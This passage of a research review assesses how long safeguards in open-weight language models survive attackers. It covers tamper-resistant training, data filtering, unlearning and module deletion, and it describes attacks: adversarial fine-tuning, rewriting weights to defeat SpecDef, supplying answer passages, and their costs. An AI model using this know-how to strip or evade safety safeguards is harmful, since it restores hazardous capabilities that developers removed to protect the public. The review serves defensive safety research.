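| TAR | 29 | 31 | 66 |
| SpecDef | 20 | 20 (collapsed) | Never (collapsed) |

TAR's score hardly changed over 510 of the smallest steps, which fits the claim that it resists hundreds of steps, but its protection was gone after 66 larger ones. A step count is therefore a poor measure of resistance unless it holds for every step size an attacker might reasonably try. By this stricter standard, TAR delayed relearning more than any other method in the table except SpecDef, but 66 steps is still very little training.

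One other model lasted longer than TAR, taking 126 steps to pass 60 percent. O'Brien and colleagues had pretrained it on text filtered to remove hazardous material. It is a different model from the rest, so the comparison is only rough.

SpecDef models collapsed after about ten steps at every step size. Rosati and colleagues count this as a success because the attacker is left with a useless model. But the attacker still has the downloaded copy and can try another method.

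### A limit on slowing

Rosati and colleagues proved that their own defence fails against an attacker who understands it. Let *M* be the largest factor by which any layer's weights can stretch the numbers that pass through it, which is what SpecDef increases. The theorem shows that an attacker can rewrite the model in an equivalent form with about *k* times as many layers and reduce this factor to

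*M*^(1/*k*)

If the developer has increased *M* to a million, an attacker can reduce it to a thousand by doubling the number of layers, or to a hundred by tripling them. The attacker's costs grow only in proportion to the size of the model, while the protection shrinks much faster. The developer can raise *M* again, but the attacker can offset a thousandfold increase by adding only a few more layers for each original one.

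The experiments support this. On a model with 360 million weights, undoing SpecDef required making the protected model four to ten times larger, depending on the strength of the defence. In the slowest case, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, which would slow an attacker but hardly stop one.

A companion theorem rules out a cleverer version of the same defence. Under common assumptions about how these models work, the only way to raise the curvature without limit while keeping the model's behaviour unchanged is through the weight matrices, where the attack applies. Nobody can change the atomic masses that make uranium hard to enrich, but SpecDef's difficulty comes from how the developer has written the weights, and an attacker can write them differently.

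Rosati and colleagues conclude that any method that works by slowing fine-tuning is vulnerable to this attack. That seems right for methods that rely on curvature, but it is less clear for a model that has really lost the knowledge. Rewriting the weights in an equivalent form cannot supply missing facts, so the model would still have to learn them.

Stronger guarantees are possible under narrower assumptions. SpecDef provably slows ordinary fine-tuning as long as nobody tries to defeat it, and in tests it also withstood three more advanced training methods that take curvature into account. Later theoretical results help explain why a method works, but they don't guarantee a minimum number of fine-tuning steps to undo its effect. PATCHER's theorems limit the error in its training signal but not the amount of fine-tuning a safeguard will survive. Xiao and colleagues' formula predicts how fast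 relearning reverses a change, but only for a linear approximation of the model.

### Careless and poorly equipped users

Defenders of these methods reply that most people who fine-tune a model are not determined attackers. Rosati and colleagues distinguish safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the safeguard, from security, where somebody is. They think slowing fine-tuning is useful for safety, because it makes users less likely to remove a safeguard by accident. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for tamper resistance, cites several studies in which harmless fine-tuning did weaken a model's safeguards.

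Tamirisa and colleagues add a legal reason to make safeguards harder to remove. American tort law requires developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and releasing a model whose safeguards anyone can easily remove might not meet that standard. A defence can be a reasonable precaution even if it can be broken.

The argument is strongest for accidents, where nobody is trying to get around the defence and modest resistance may be enough. It is weaker for people who want the hazardous knowledge but lack the skill or equipment to restore it. Rosati and colleagues expect high training costs to deter them, though not a state that is developing weapons. But once one capable person pays to restore the knowledge and posts the new weights online, everyone else can download them without any fine-tuning.

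## Does keeping the knowledge out of training last longer?

Unlearning and tamper-resistant training start with a model that already has the hazardous knowledge. With data filtering, the developer removes text on the hazardous subject before pretraining, so the model never learns from it. This is closer to never enriching uranium than to downblending it. Most of the separative work needed for a weapon has already been done in making reactor fuel, so a state that starts with natural uranium instead has all of that work left to do. Similarly, fine-tuning an unlearned model may only uncover knowledge that pretraining left in the weights, but anyone who wants that knowledge in a filtered model has to teach it.

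The resemblance is limited because a filtered model has still learned grammar, chemistry and ordinary biology, which help it pick up a related subject quickly. Filtering also can't remove knowledge from an existing model, so the developer has to pretrain a new one. Published estimates of the fine-tuning needed to make up for the missing text range from about 100,000 to more than 300 million tokens, and much of that spread comes from differences between the tests.

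### Filtering whole documents

The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their 6.9-billion-weight models on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on another 50 billion with a larger share of high-quality and specialist material.

The filter has two stages. First, a program searches every document for terms from a list that a language model compiled from papers on the subject being filtered out. About 92 percent of documents contain too few of these terms to be flagged and go straight into training. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then checks the rest and removes those it scores as hazardous. The first stage would flag a sentence advising people to cover their coughs to avoid spreading pathogens, but the second would keep it. Because the word search clears most documents, the classifier added only about 0.83 percent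 to the computation used in training.

For the strongest filter, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word search flagged, which came to 8.4 percent of the general text and 9.4 percent of the later material. For a weaker version, they applied both stages to the later material and removed about 5 percent of it. They chose to remove too much rather than too little, and much of what they removed was harmless. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) put the precision of the hazardous-biology classifier at 44 percent, so more than half of the documents it flagged did not belong to the forget domain.

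Standard tests of general ability showed no damage from this over-filtering. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on the version of WMDP in which the model never sees the choices side by side. They scored higher on the multiple-choice version, where circuit breaking, one of the unlearning methods, lowered scores slightly more than filtering did. Filtering and unlearning are therefore about equally good at lowering scores, but they differ when somebody trains the model further.

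### What fine-tuning brought back

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on papers about the subject the models were meant not to know, for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. They report that the models pretrained on filtered data were still resistant to learning the subject at the end, and that this resistance lasted more than ten times as long as that of models with safeguards added after pretraining.

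It is less clear how much of the gap to the unfiltered model remained by then, because O'Brien and colleagues show it only as curves on a graph. For the test without visible choices, the graph covers accuracies from about 25 to 45 percent, so the two kinds of model were at most about 20 points apart, and fine-tuning closed an unstated part of that gap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes the same experiment as one in which recovery took up to 10,000 steps. Recovery within 10,000 steps is a very different finding from resistance through 10,000 steps, and a figure for the remaining gap would have shown which is right.

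The result also depends on the attack. In the comparison of defences by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, one of these filtered models resisted attack for only 126 steps. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks might extract more than theirs. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that filtering was what slowed recovery.

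The evidence on harmless fine-tuning is stronger. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on encyclopedia articles unrelated to biology, the models' WMDP scores did not change, but the same training quickly undid circuit breaking. The filtered models therefore probably had little hidden knowledge to revive, and ordinary users are unlikely to restore it by accident.

A developer can combine filtering with circuit breaking, which made the filtered models more resistant to prompts containing worked examples and to direct manipulation of their activations. Circuit breaking also helped when the prompt itself supplied the answer, which filtering cannot prevent. Adding false information to the training text failed. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers from the forget domain to make them wrong, then mixed them into the training text, expecting a misinformed model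 to be harder to correct than an ignorant one. The false papers often raised the WMDP score instead, perhaps because they made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

### What an attacker would need

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not many. Anyone who can run the first hundred can run the rest with the same equipment and skill, at little extra cost. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of these runs would cost about $50 in rented computing.

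Suitable text may be harder to get than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues used a ready-made collection of 24,453 papers from the WMDP project. The project's documents and questions together cost more than $200,000 to produce. They suggest that a comparable collection could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars, and that one on truly hazardous material would be even harder to assemble because it would require expertise. Nobody has measured how good such a collection would have to be.

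If they are right, filtering has an advantage over unlearning that step counts don't measure. An attacker may need no special material to reverse unlearning, but a filtered model cannot recover facts it never had, so the attacker has to find those facts first. An attacker who had them would need the model less, though the model could still help by explaining the facts, connecting them and answering questions about them.

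### Filtering token by token

When only a few sentences in a document are hazardous, a filter that works on whole documents either discards the useful text along with them or lets them through. Models can learn even from short passages. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases quoted in the English documents it was trained on.

Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They trained a classifier to use the words on both sides of each token to judge whether it was medical, since a word like "virus" may refer to medicine or computing. In one treatment, the model still read the medical tokens, but training did not reward it for predicting them. In the other, they also replaced each medical token with a blank marker, so the model never saw it. This made some sentences hard to follow but removed more medical knowledge.

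Among models with equally little medical knowledge, those trained on token-filtered text predicted biology papers better than those trained on document-filtered text. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, scored near chance on two medical examinations but did about as well as an unfiltered model on subjects outside biology and medicine. When asked ordinary health questions, the filtered models usually used medical words incorrectly; one answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

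The most quoted result is that token filtering caused a "7000× compute slowdown" in medicine. This is a ratio:

slowdown = computation used to pretrain the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

A slowdown of 7,000 means that the filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model pretrained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30. The smallest model in the series used roughly a thousandth of the computation of the largest, so the 7,000 figure appears to come from extending a trend line beyond the models Rathi and Radford trained.

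The ratio of 7,000 measures how inefficiently a model learns medicine from text with the medicine taken out. It doesn't mean that an attacker would need 7,000 times as much compute as the developer, because an attacker would fine-tune the model on medical papers, from which it learns far faster. Reversing the best token filtering took 13 times as much fine-tuning as reversing RMU, while reversing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much.

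Rathi and Radford also tested the common worry that a model cannot learn to refuse questions about a subject filtered out of its training data. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The token-filtered model, trained with medical tokens blanked out, refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused harmless requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suspect that the task is easy for a token-filtered model because it only has to separate words it has been trained on from words it has not. That distinction would not help a developer who wanted the model to answer some medical questions and refuse others.

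### Suppression during pretraining

Filtering removes documents about a subject, but it doesn't stop the model from inferring knowledge of that subject from the text that remains. To counter this, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filter out medical documents and pretrain on the rest, but after every 50 ordinary steps they insert one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the discarded documents. That step makes the model worse at predicting those documents.

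Gradient ascent badly damages a finished model. It did much less damage during pretraining, possibly because the ordinary training steps kept repairing whatever else it disturbed. Glarou and Jaggi tried six more elaborate ways of suppressing medical knowledge on their smallest model, and none gave a better balance between resistance and general ability.

They then fine-tuned each model on medical research papers and counted the tokens it needed to predict such papers as accurately as a model of the same size trained on unfiltered data. The table gives the results in millions of tokens. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to models they had already trained on filtered data.

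| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, DETER increased the fine-tuning needed to restore the knowledge about 20-fold, and its advantage grew with each increase in size. General ability fell slightly and biology ability fell more, though at the largest size biology fell less than it did under token filtering.

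These are still tiny amounts of training. The 2.09 million tokens are about 0.01 percent of the largest model's pretraining tokens, and every method in the table failed within the tests. The factor of 20 also applies only to predicting medical papers. On medical questions, the DETER model did worse than the document-filtered one throughout, but by the end of fine-tuning it did no worse than the token-filtered one. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, so some differences between neighbouring rows may be due to chance.

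One of their side experiments shows that judging any of these methods before fine-tuning can mislead. Training software keeps a running record of recent gradients and uses it to adjust each step. When the ordinary steps and the suppression steps shared this record, the finished model appeared to contain far less medical knowledge, but nearly all of that difference disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Sharing the record also did much more damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

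### Why the figures for filtering differ so much

Glarou and Jaggi reported that an attacker can undo filtering by training a model on 100,000 tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million tokens and reported that their filtered models still resisted recovery of the removed knowledge. Both results can be correct, because the two teams filtered out different subjects, used different filters and model sizes, and measured recovery differently.

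How each study measured recovery probably matters most. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer specialist questions, which requires particular facts. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted the next token in a medical paper, which depends in large part on vocabulary, phrasing and the standard layout of a paper. Their unfiltered model was also easy to match, because it had learned its medicine from educational web pages, while the attacker's model was trained on research papers, the same kind of text used in the test. Brief training on such papers could close the gap by teaching the model how they are written, before it had learned much medicine.

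Glarou and Jaggi's choice of subject and filter also made recovery easier. Medicine is very broad, and much of it remains in the four-fifths of the text they kept. Before fine-tuning, their document-filtered model had a much smaller deficit on medical questions than their token-filtered one, so it had less to regain. O'Brien and colleagues targeted a narrower subject and discarded any document that mentioned it more than in passing.

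Finally, the unfiltered model with 1 billion weights was trained on only about 20 billion tokens, compared with 550 billion for the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance*. It presumably learned less, so it would be easier to match.

An experiment by Shilov and colleagues suggests that size is not the main reason. They trained models with 254 million weights on Wikipedia with the biology articles removed. To predict biology articles as well as an unfiltered model, the filtered model needed 85 million tokens of biology, or 92 million if medicine, chemistry and environmental science had also been removed. A model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million. The filtered models were a quarter of the size of Glarou and Jaggi's largest and took more than 800 times as many tokens to recover, although both teams measured how well models predicted text, not how well they answered questions. In Shilov's experiment,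 however, the unfiltered model had trained on the same kind of article used in the test. It had trained on about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7 percent of its 3.7 billion training tokens), so an attacker had to supply well over half that amount to match it.

No single number of tokens therefore describes how long filtering lasts. Comparisons within one study are safer, and in these three language-model studies, filtering before pretraining lasted longer than unlearning alone. The ratio ranges from 1.5 for Rathi and Radford's document filter to more than ten for *Deep Ignorance*.

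### Larger models

Rathi and Radford's larger models needed proportionally less fine-tuning to recover, but the gap in medical ability caused by filtering also grew with model size.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, found a different pattern in protein language models. These models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins instead of from words, and biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3, two well-known open-weight biology models, left viral sequences out of the training data as a precaution. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins.

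As in language models, the filter reduced performance on the forget domain more in larger models and barely affected performance elsewhere. But one viral family, the retroviruses, accounted for more than three-quarters of the largest model's loss in predicting viral sequences. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance at every model size, and the most expensive case cost $47 to $79 in computing.

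The computing needed for recovery grew with model size, and the largest model took three to six times as much as the next largest. Maiwald and colleagues also found that recovery took a larger share of the pretraining data in larger models, the reverse of what Rathi and Radford had reported. A difference in method may explain the disagreement, since Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more text, while Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount. Most of the extra computing for the largest protein model comes from larger models needing more computing per token, so it is unclear whether the number of tokens needed for recovery was still rising at that size.

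### Confining the knowledge to removable weights

Filtering depends on labels, and the model learns from any hazardous documents the filter misses. Shilov and colleagues propose selective gradient masking, which aims to keep what the model learns about the hazardous subject in a small set of weights that the developer sets to zero after training. The method reserves a few weights in every layer for this purpose. When the training text is about the hazardous subject, the program updates only the reserved weights. When the text is clearly harmless, the program switches them off so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. When the label is uncertain, the program updates all the weights.

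The method tolerates missing labels because of an effect called absorption. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly updates them too. Shilov and colleagues measured this on a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. A model trained on filtered data would have learned from all of that text. After deletion, their model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from fewer than 1 million tokens.

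In the Wikipedia experiment, the model recovered from the deletion of its biology weights after 92 million tokens, the same number as the model trained with the stricter of the two filters. It kept more medical and chemistry knowledge than that model, but its training was about 6 percent less efficient.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to models with up to 5 billion weights. They add a separate module for each sensitive subject, such as virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language in one set of experiments. Removing a module gives nearly the same model as filtering its subject out of the training data. A single training run can produce every combination of modules, whereas filtering would require pretraining a separate model for each one.

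Their results also favour modules over filtering when labels are missing. With only half of the training text labelled, a filtered model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does 85 percent of the way through its training. With modules, the figure was 60 percent, which is still far from ignorance, partly because much of any text is ordinary language that both models learn elsewhere.

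Roland and colleagues provide only weak evidence on reversal. They fine-tuned every model, whatever its size, on about 500,000 tokens, which they describe as the budget of a limited adversary, and they expect partial recovery with more. Larger models were trained on more data, so 500,000 tokens is a smaller share of their training data. The apparent gain in resistance with size therefore comes partly from the design of the test.

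Deleting weights also leaves the developer with a hazardous version of the model to guard. Filtering doesn't create one, but a developer who trains with modules has the complete model until they destroy it, and may want to keep it for trusted customers. Anyone who stole it would have the capability without any fine-tuning. A government that dilutes part of its uranium and stores the rest has a similar problem.

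### Copying an unlearned model into a new one

A developer who has already trained a model on unfiltered data can use distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). If the teacher has first gone through ordinary unlearning, its outputs no longer express the hazardous knowledge, though its weights may still contain it. A student that starts from random weights and learns only from those outputs has little chance to acquire that knowledge. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that this makes a model significantly more resistant to relearning.

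The drawback is that the developer has to train a model from scratch again, though the labels for a perfect filter are no longer necessary. A cheaper version damages the unlearned model's weights with random noise and then repairs them by distillation from the undamaged copy. Siddiqui and colleagues used noise and repair on image classifiers in much the same way. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge and makes the repair longer. The paper measures the benefit on a scale where ordinary unlearning scores 0 and data filtering scores 1:

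robustness = (*P* − *P*ᵤ) / (*P*_f − *P*ᵤ)

Here *P* is the performance of the noised and repaired model, *P*ᵤ is the performance of a model with unlearning alone, and *P*_f is the performance of a filtered model. Resistance increased steadily with the amount of computing used for repair, so a developer could choose how much resistance to add.

This is the closest unlearning has come to filtering, but the evidence is thin. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the experiments used models with at most 500 million weights and no more than 500 steps of fine-tuning. The results for TAR are a reason to be cautious about any defence that has only faced short attacks by its designers.

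### Where filtering has failed

The least encouraging result for filtering comes from OpenAI's gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model before release to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and were at most marginally more capable in biology than other open-weight models. This reassured OpenAI about the release, but it doesn't show that filtering worked. Casper and colleagues cite the same study as finding one implementation of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss.

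It is hard to tell why it failed where *Deep Ignorance* succeeded. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filter matter a great deal, but developers often don't report how much text they removed or how much computing they used to find it. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what several leading companies had published about their filters and found that none explained precisely what it had removed or how it had judged the result. The test may also have played a part, because Wallace and colleagues let the model browse the web during its biology training, and a model that can look things up depends less on the facts a filter removed.

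Casper and colleagues see a pattern in the other failures, which came from filters aimed at niche scientific topics. Filters that removed a whole field of science or engineering did produce lasting ignorance. Narrow filters probably fail because they leave neighbouring material in place, and a model that has learned this material needs few examples to learn the rest. The waste in *Deep Ignorance* may therefore have been useful. O'Brien and colleagues discarded thousands of harmless biology papers along with the hazardous ones, and this may have removed background knowledge that would have made relearning easy. A more precise filter would spare more legitimate science, but its effect might not last as long.

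Filters meant to change behaviour have done no better. Removing toxic text from training data does not reliably stop a model from producing it after fine-tuning, and some models trained on cleaned text were easier to manipulate with prompts than models trained on highly toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small number of documents. A model can be insulting or go along with a harmful request without knowing any rare facts, so there is no particular set of documents to remove.

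Cybersecurity may be the hardest case because the knowledge is precise but its harmful and useful parts overlap. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit a model's ability to attack computer systems without weakening its ability to defend them. Removing every explanation of how break-ins work would also remove much of what a defender needs to prevent them.

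## Can the cost of reversal be measured or guaranteed?

Engineers can use a few enrichment percentages to calculate the effort needed to turn reactor fuel back into weapons material, and they express it in a standard unit. People who test AI models have no standard unit for the effort needed to restore a removed capability. They count training steps, tokens, computation or dollars, and a safeguard can look durable by one measure and weak by another. No one has proved a minimum effort, by any measure, for restoring knowledge to a model.

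### Why one unit works for uranium

Eurostat's glossary entry *Separative work unit (SWU)* (2021) lists separative work as the standard measure of enrichment effort. Holdren gives three other measures: the uranium fed in, the number of centrifuges needed to finish in a given time, and the electricity used. Separative work doesn't depend on the plant's technology, as the centrifuge and electricity figures do, so an inspector can calculate it for a plant that nobody has seen.

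The result is also the minimum separative work that any plant needs to do the job, though a badly run plant can use more. The unit does not depend on prices.

### Steps, tokens, computing and money

Most studies of tamper resistance count training steps, but whoever runs the training chooses how much text each step contains. In the *Deep Ignorance* attacks, a step covered about 30,000 tokens. When Glarou and Jaggi pretrained their DETER models, a step covered about 330,000. The 2.09 million tokens that later undid their largest model would fill fewer than seven of its pretraining steps. How much each step changes the model also matters. Rosati and colleagues showed that larger steps broke TAR far sooner than small ones.

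Tokens are a steadier measure because a token count directly measures the amount of text. But it doesn't show what a model can learn from the text, or whether the model has already seen it. The longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens, which came from training twice on about 150 million tokens of text. Processing a token also takes more computation in a larger model, roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

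The amount of computing is the closest of these measures to separative work, because it reflects both the amount of text and the size of the model and doesn't depend on prices. However, it varies with the attacker's method, and a better method may need much less. Glarou and Jaggi therefore tried several training settings for each model and reported the result for whichever needed the fewest tokens. This gives a fairer estimate of the minimum, although it leaves out the computing used to try the other settings.

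All these counts cover only attacks that train the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a worst-case test has to cover everything a user could do to a safeguard in the weights, including steering the model's activations, editing its weights directly, pruning some of them, storing them less precisely and merging the model with another. Several of these methods need no training text, so an attack that used them could succeed with zero training tokens. Casper and colleagues report that researchers have not yet seriously tried these methods against models built to resist tampering.

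A user can also defeat filtering without changing the weights, by giving the model a passage that contains the answer. Circuit breaking helps against this, but no model that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning and passages together. They point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it without a model. That is true of a single fact, but Casper and colleagues note that human experts search for answers better than novices do, and that nobody seems to have tested whether the same applies to large models.

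Money is the easiest measure for outsiders to understand. The longest *Deep Ignorance* attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, which Maiwald and colleagues priced at about $50. That price will change with the market and excludes the attacker's time. It may be close to the whole cost for someone who already fine-tunes models, but a beginner would also have to learn how, and none of the published figures account for that.

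Results are hard to compare because so many measures are in use, and *TamperBench* describes the field as being in "a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation". Developers rarely publish any figure. In August 2026 Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release.

### A score for the whole attack

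Many studies test a model before an attack and again at the end. A safeguard that fails at step 50 and one that fails at step 400 then get the same result, although the second lasted eight times as long. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, a workshop paper, propose testing the model throughout the attack and adding up the results. At each step *t* they calculate

score(*t*) = (1 − accuracy on WMDP biology) × (average accuracy on three general tests)

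The tamper resistance integral is the area under this score over the whole attack. Multiplying the score's two parts prevents a model from scoring high by being safe but useless. Multiplying them at each step also prevents a model from getting credit for being safe early in the attack and capable late in it.

Each of eleven models underwent four attacks of 500 steps and was tested every 100 steps. The published scores are averages over the attack, so they lie between 0 and 1.

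| Model | Tamper defence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | None | 0.358 |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B | Circuit breaking | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B | TAR | 0.145 |

Latent adversarial training, the best of the three defences, disturbs a model's activations during training so that it learns to behave safely anyway. It scored only 0.005 better than the undefended Llama, while changing the amount of text in each step moved the undefended model's score by 0.022. The two scores being compared also come from slightly different models, so the table gives no real evidence that the defence helped.

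Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no tamper defence, came first. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully chosen synthetic training text may have worked like a filter. There may be a simpler explanation, because under the formula a model scores well if it has strong general ability and knows little biology, whatever the reason. A capable model that knows little biology can therefore outscore a well-defended one.

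TAR's low score is more informative. Its safety component averaged 0.917, so the model answered only about 8 percent of the biology questions correctly, far fewer than it would have by guessing. The model had probably stopped giving usable answers, and its general accuracy of about 14 percent supports this.

The score also has practical limits. Fine-tuning undoes most defences within a few dozen steps, so testing every 100 steps misses the period when they fail. A 500-step test is also too short to distinguish a safeguard that would last 600 steps from one that would last 10,000. Unlike separative work, the score is an average between 0 and 1 that can't be converted into the resources an attacker would need.

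### Tokens as a share of pretraining

We can roughly compare a model with uranium by measuring an attacker's work as a share of the original work. Holdren's figures imply that a plant starting from reactor fuel enriched to 5 percent still has to do 29 percent of the separative work for weapons-grade uranium. For a model, the nearest equivalent is the number of fine-tuning tokens as a share of pretraining tokens. Fine-tuning a model takes about as much computing per token as pretraining it, so this is roughly the share of computing too.

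| Method | Fine-tuning tokens | Pretraining tokens | Share | Result at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering, DETER study | 0.10 million | 20.6 billion | 0.0005% | Matched the unfiltered model |
| DETER | 2.09 million | 20.6 billion | 0.01% | Matched the unfiltered model |
| Strong filter, *Deep Ignorance* | 305 million | 550 billion | 0.06% | Test ended; full recovery not measured |

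The share for uranium is about 500 times the *Deep Ignorance* share and nearly 3,000 times DETER's. Using Carlson's lower estimate for uranium, 16 percent, it would still be almost 300 times the *Deep Ignorance* share. The *Deep Ignorance* figure is also uncertain because it only marks the point at which O'Brien and colleagues stopped. Full recovery might take more, and a better attack might take less.

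The size of these gaps depends heavily on which training text the fine-tuning tokens are compared with. Most pretraining text has nothing to do with the hazardous subject, and a developer who added ten times as much of this unrelated text would cut the fine-tuning tokens' share of the total to about a tenth without necessarily making the attacker's job easier. In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, recovery took 85 million tokens, or 2.3 percent of all the training text but 62 percent of the biology text. DETER's share is small either way, since its 2.09 million tokens are only 0.05 percent of the about 4 billion that the study's filter removed.

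The endpoints in this comparison also aren't equivalent. Enrichment ends at a definite concentration of uranium-235, whereas a model in the DETER study only had to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model to count as recovered.

Whether the work has to be repeated matters more than either of these. A plant has to do the remaining separative work for every kilogram of uranium, so the total effort grows with the amount of material, whereas an attacker can fine-tune a model once and then copy it with almost no effort. Even if both shares were 29 percent, uranium would be harder to convert back in large quantities.

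### The price of suitable text

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that needing 10,000 fine-tuning steps would stop an attacker, and think good training text may be the main bottleneck. They estimate that this text would cost tens of thousands of dollars, based on the total cost of WMDP. That total covered test questions as well as documents, and cybersecurity and chemistry as well as biology. Documents on one subject could therefore cost an attacker much less, or they could cost more, since WMDP deliberately avoids truly hazardous material.

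Unlike separative work, a collection of text also has to be assembled only once. The WMDP project shares its biology documents with researchers who register, so O'Brien and colleagues could use them without assembling their own. A hazardous collection would be just as easy to copy if it leaked. The scarcity of hazardous text therefore protects a filtered model only until someone publishes that text.

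Published experiments show little about the cost of obtaining training text, because researchers choose subjects with plentiful text. Glarou and Jaggi, for example, could take as many medical papers as they liked from a free archive. Text may turn out to be the largest expense, but it can't serve as a unit of cost until someone measures how much a model's learning depends on the effort put into its training text.

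O'Brien and colleagues note that the risk from an open-weight model also depends on what outsiders want and what they can afford, neither of which its developer controls. Needing $50 and a collection of papers to restore a removed capability might stop a curious teenager but be trivial for a government.

### Learning in one step from no information

A successful attack puts an upper limit on the cost of reversal, but a failed attack doesn't set a lower limit, since a different one might have worked. Guaranteeing a minimum cost would require a proof that no attack can succeed for less.

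Deeb and Roger proposed a standard for removal under which the unlearned weights contain no information about the removed facts. In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues proved that meeting this standard does not guarantee that a model will take a long time to relearn those facts.

In their simplest example, a model receives a number *X*, which is either +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the right answer is *X* itself. The model has a single weight, *a*, and predicts

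*aX*

The developer releases it with *a* = 0, so it predicts zero every time. Nobody could learn anything about the right answer from a prediction that never changes, so the mutual information between the two is exactly zero. An attacker now trains the model on correct examples. Because *X*² is always 1, the loss is

½(*aX* − *X*)² = ½(*a* − 1)²

At *a* = 0 the gradient is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves *a* from 0 to 1, and the model is then right every time.

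The model learned so quickly because its input already contained the answer, and it lacked only a connection between the two. It makes no difference whether the developer set the weight to zero by unlearning or filtered the training data so that the weight never changed from zero. In a real model, *X* might correspond to knowledge of a neighbouring science.

A small change to the example gives the opposite result. Let the model predict *abX*, with two weights. If the developer releases it with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, one step is again enough. If both weights are zero, the gradient is zero too, and ordinary training never changes anything. Both versions give the same answers and contain no information about the task, but one learns it immediately and the other never does. (An attacker could free the stuck version by changing *b* by hand.)

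Information can also survive in a model that appears to have forgotten. Rosati and colleagues consider a one-weight model that trains on a single sensitive example, whose label *Y* is +1 or −1, and then on *n* harmless examples with the label zero. With steps of size *η*, the weight ends up at

*η*(1 − *η*)ⁿ*Y*

As *n* grows, this approaches zero and the model's answer becomes almost blank, but the sign of the weight still gives *Y* exactly. More harmless training makes the example slower to relearn without removing any of the information.

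They found a similar mismatch in a tiny but real language model trained to sort news stories into categories. After unlearning two of the categories, the model needed about 250 steps to relearn them. A version with random weights had not learned them after 1,000 steps, even though a simple classifier could extract slightly more information about the categories from its activations than from the unlearned model's. A version with ordinary pretraining but no training in news sorting took about 75 steps. That version was worse at the other categories, so comparing it with the unlearned model isn't quite fair. Still, the results suggest that general pretraining can matter more to the speed of learning than whatever remains of the removed knowledge.

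### The challenge to *Deep Ignorance*

Rosati and colleagues also tested the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. When they changed a model's weights in a way that left its answers unchanged, the measured advantage of filtering shrank or reversed. In their introduction, they dismiss the reported resistance as "simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model". In their discussion, they more cautiously describe the overall result as "a limit on standalone certification, not on the usefulness of unlearning or filtering".

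The cautious version fits the evidence better. The test used two models with 6.9 billion weights, three runs of each version and 293 training steps, about 3 percent of the number that O'Brien and colleagues used. The models also trained on multiple-choice questions instead of scientific papers, and were then tested on 100 questions held back from the original WMDP set. The filtered model in its original weights finished at 45 percent on those questions. Always choosing the longest answer does about as well on the full set, so the model may have learned more about the format than about biology.

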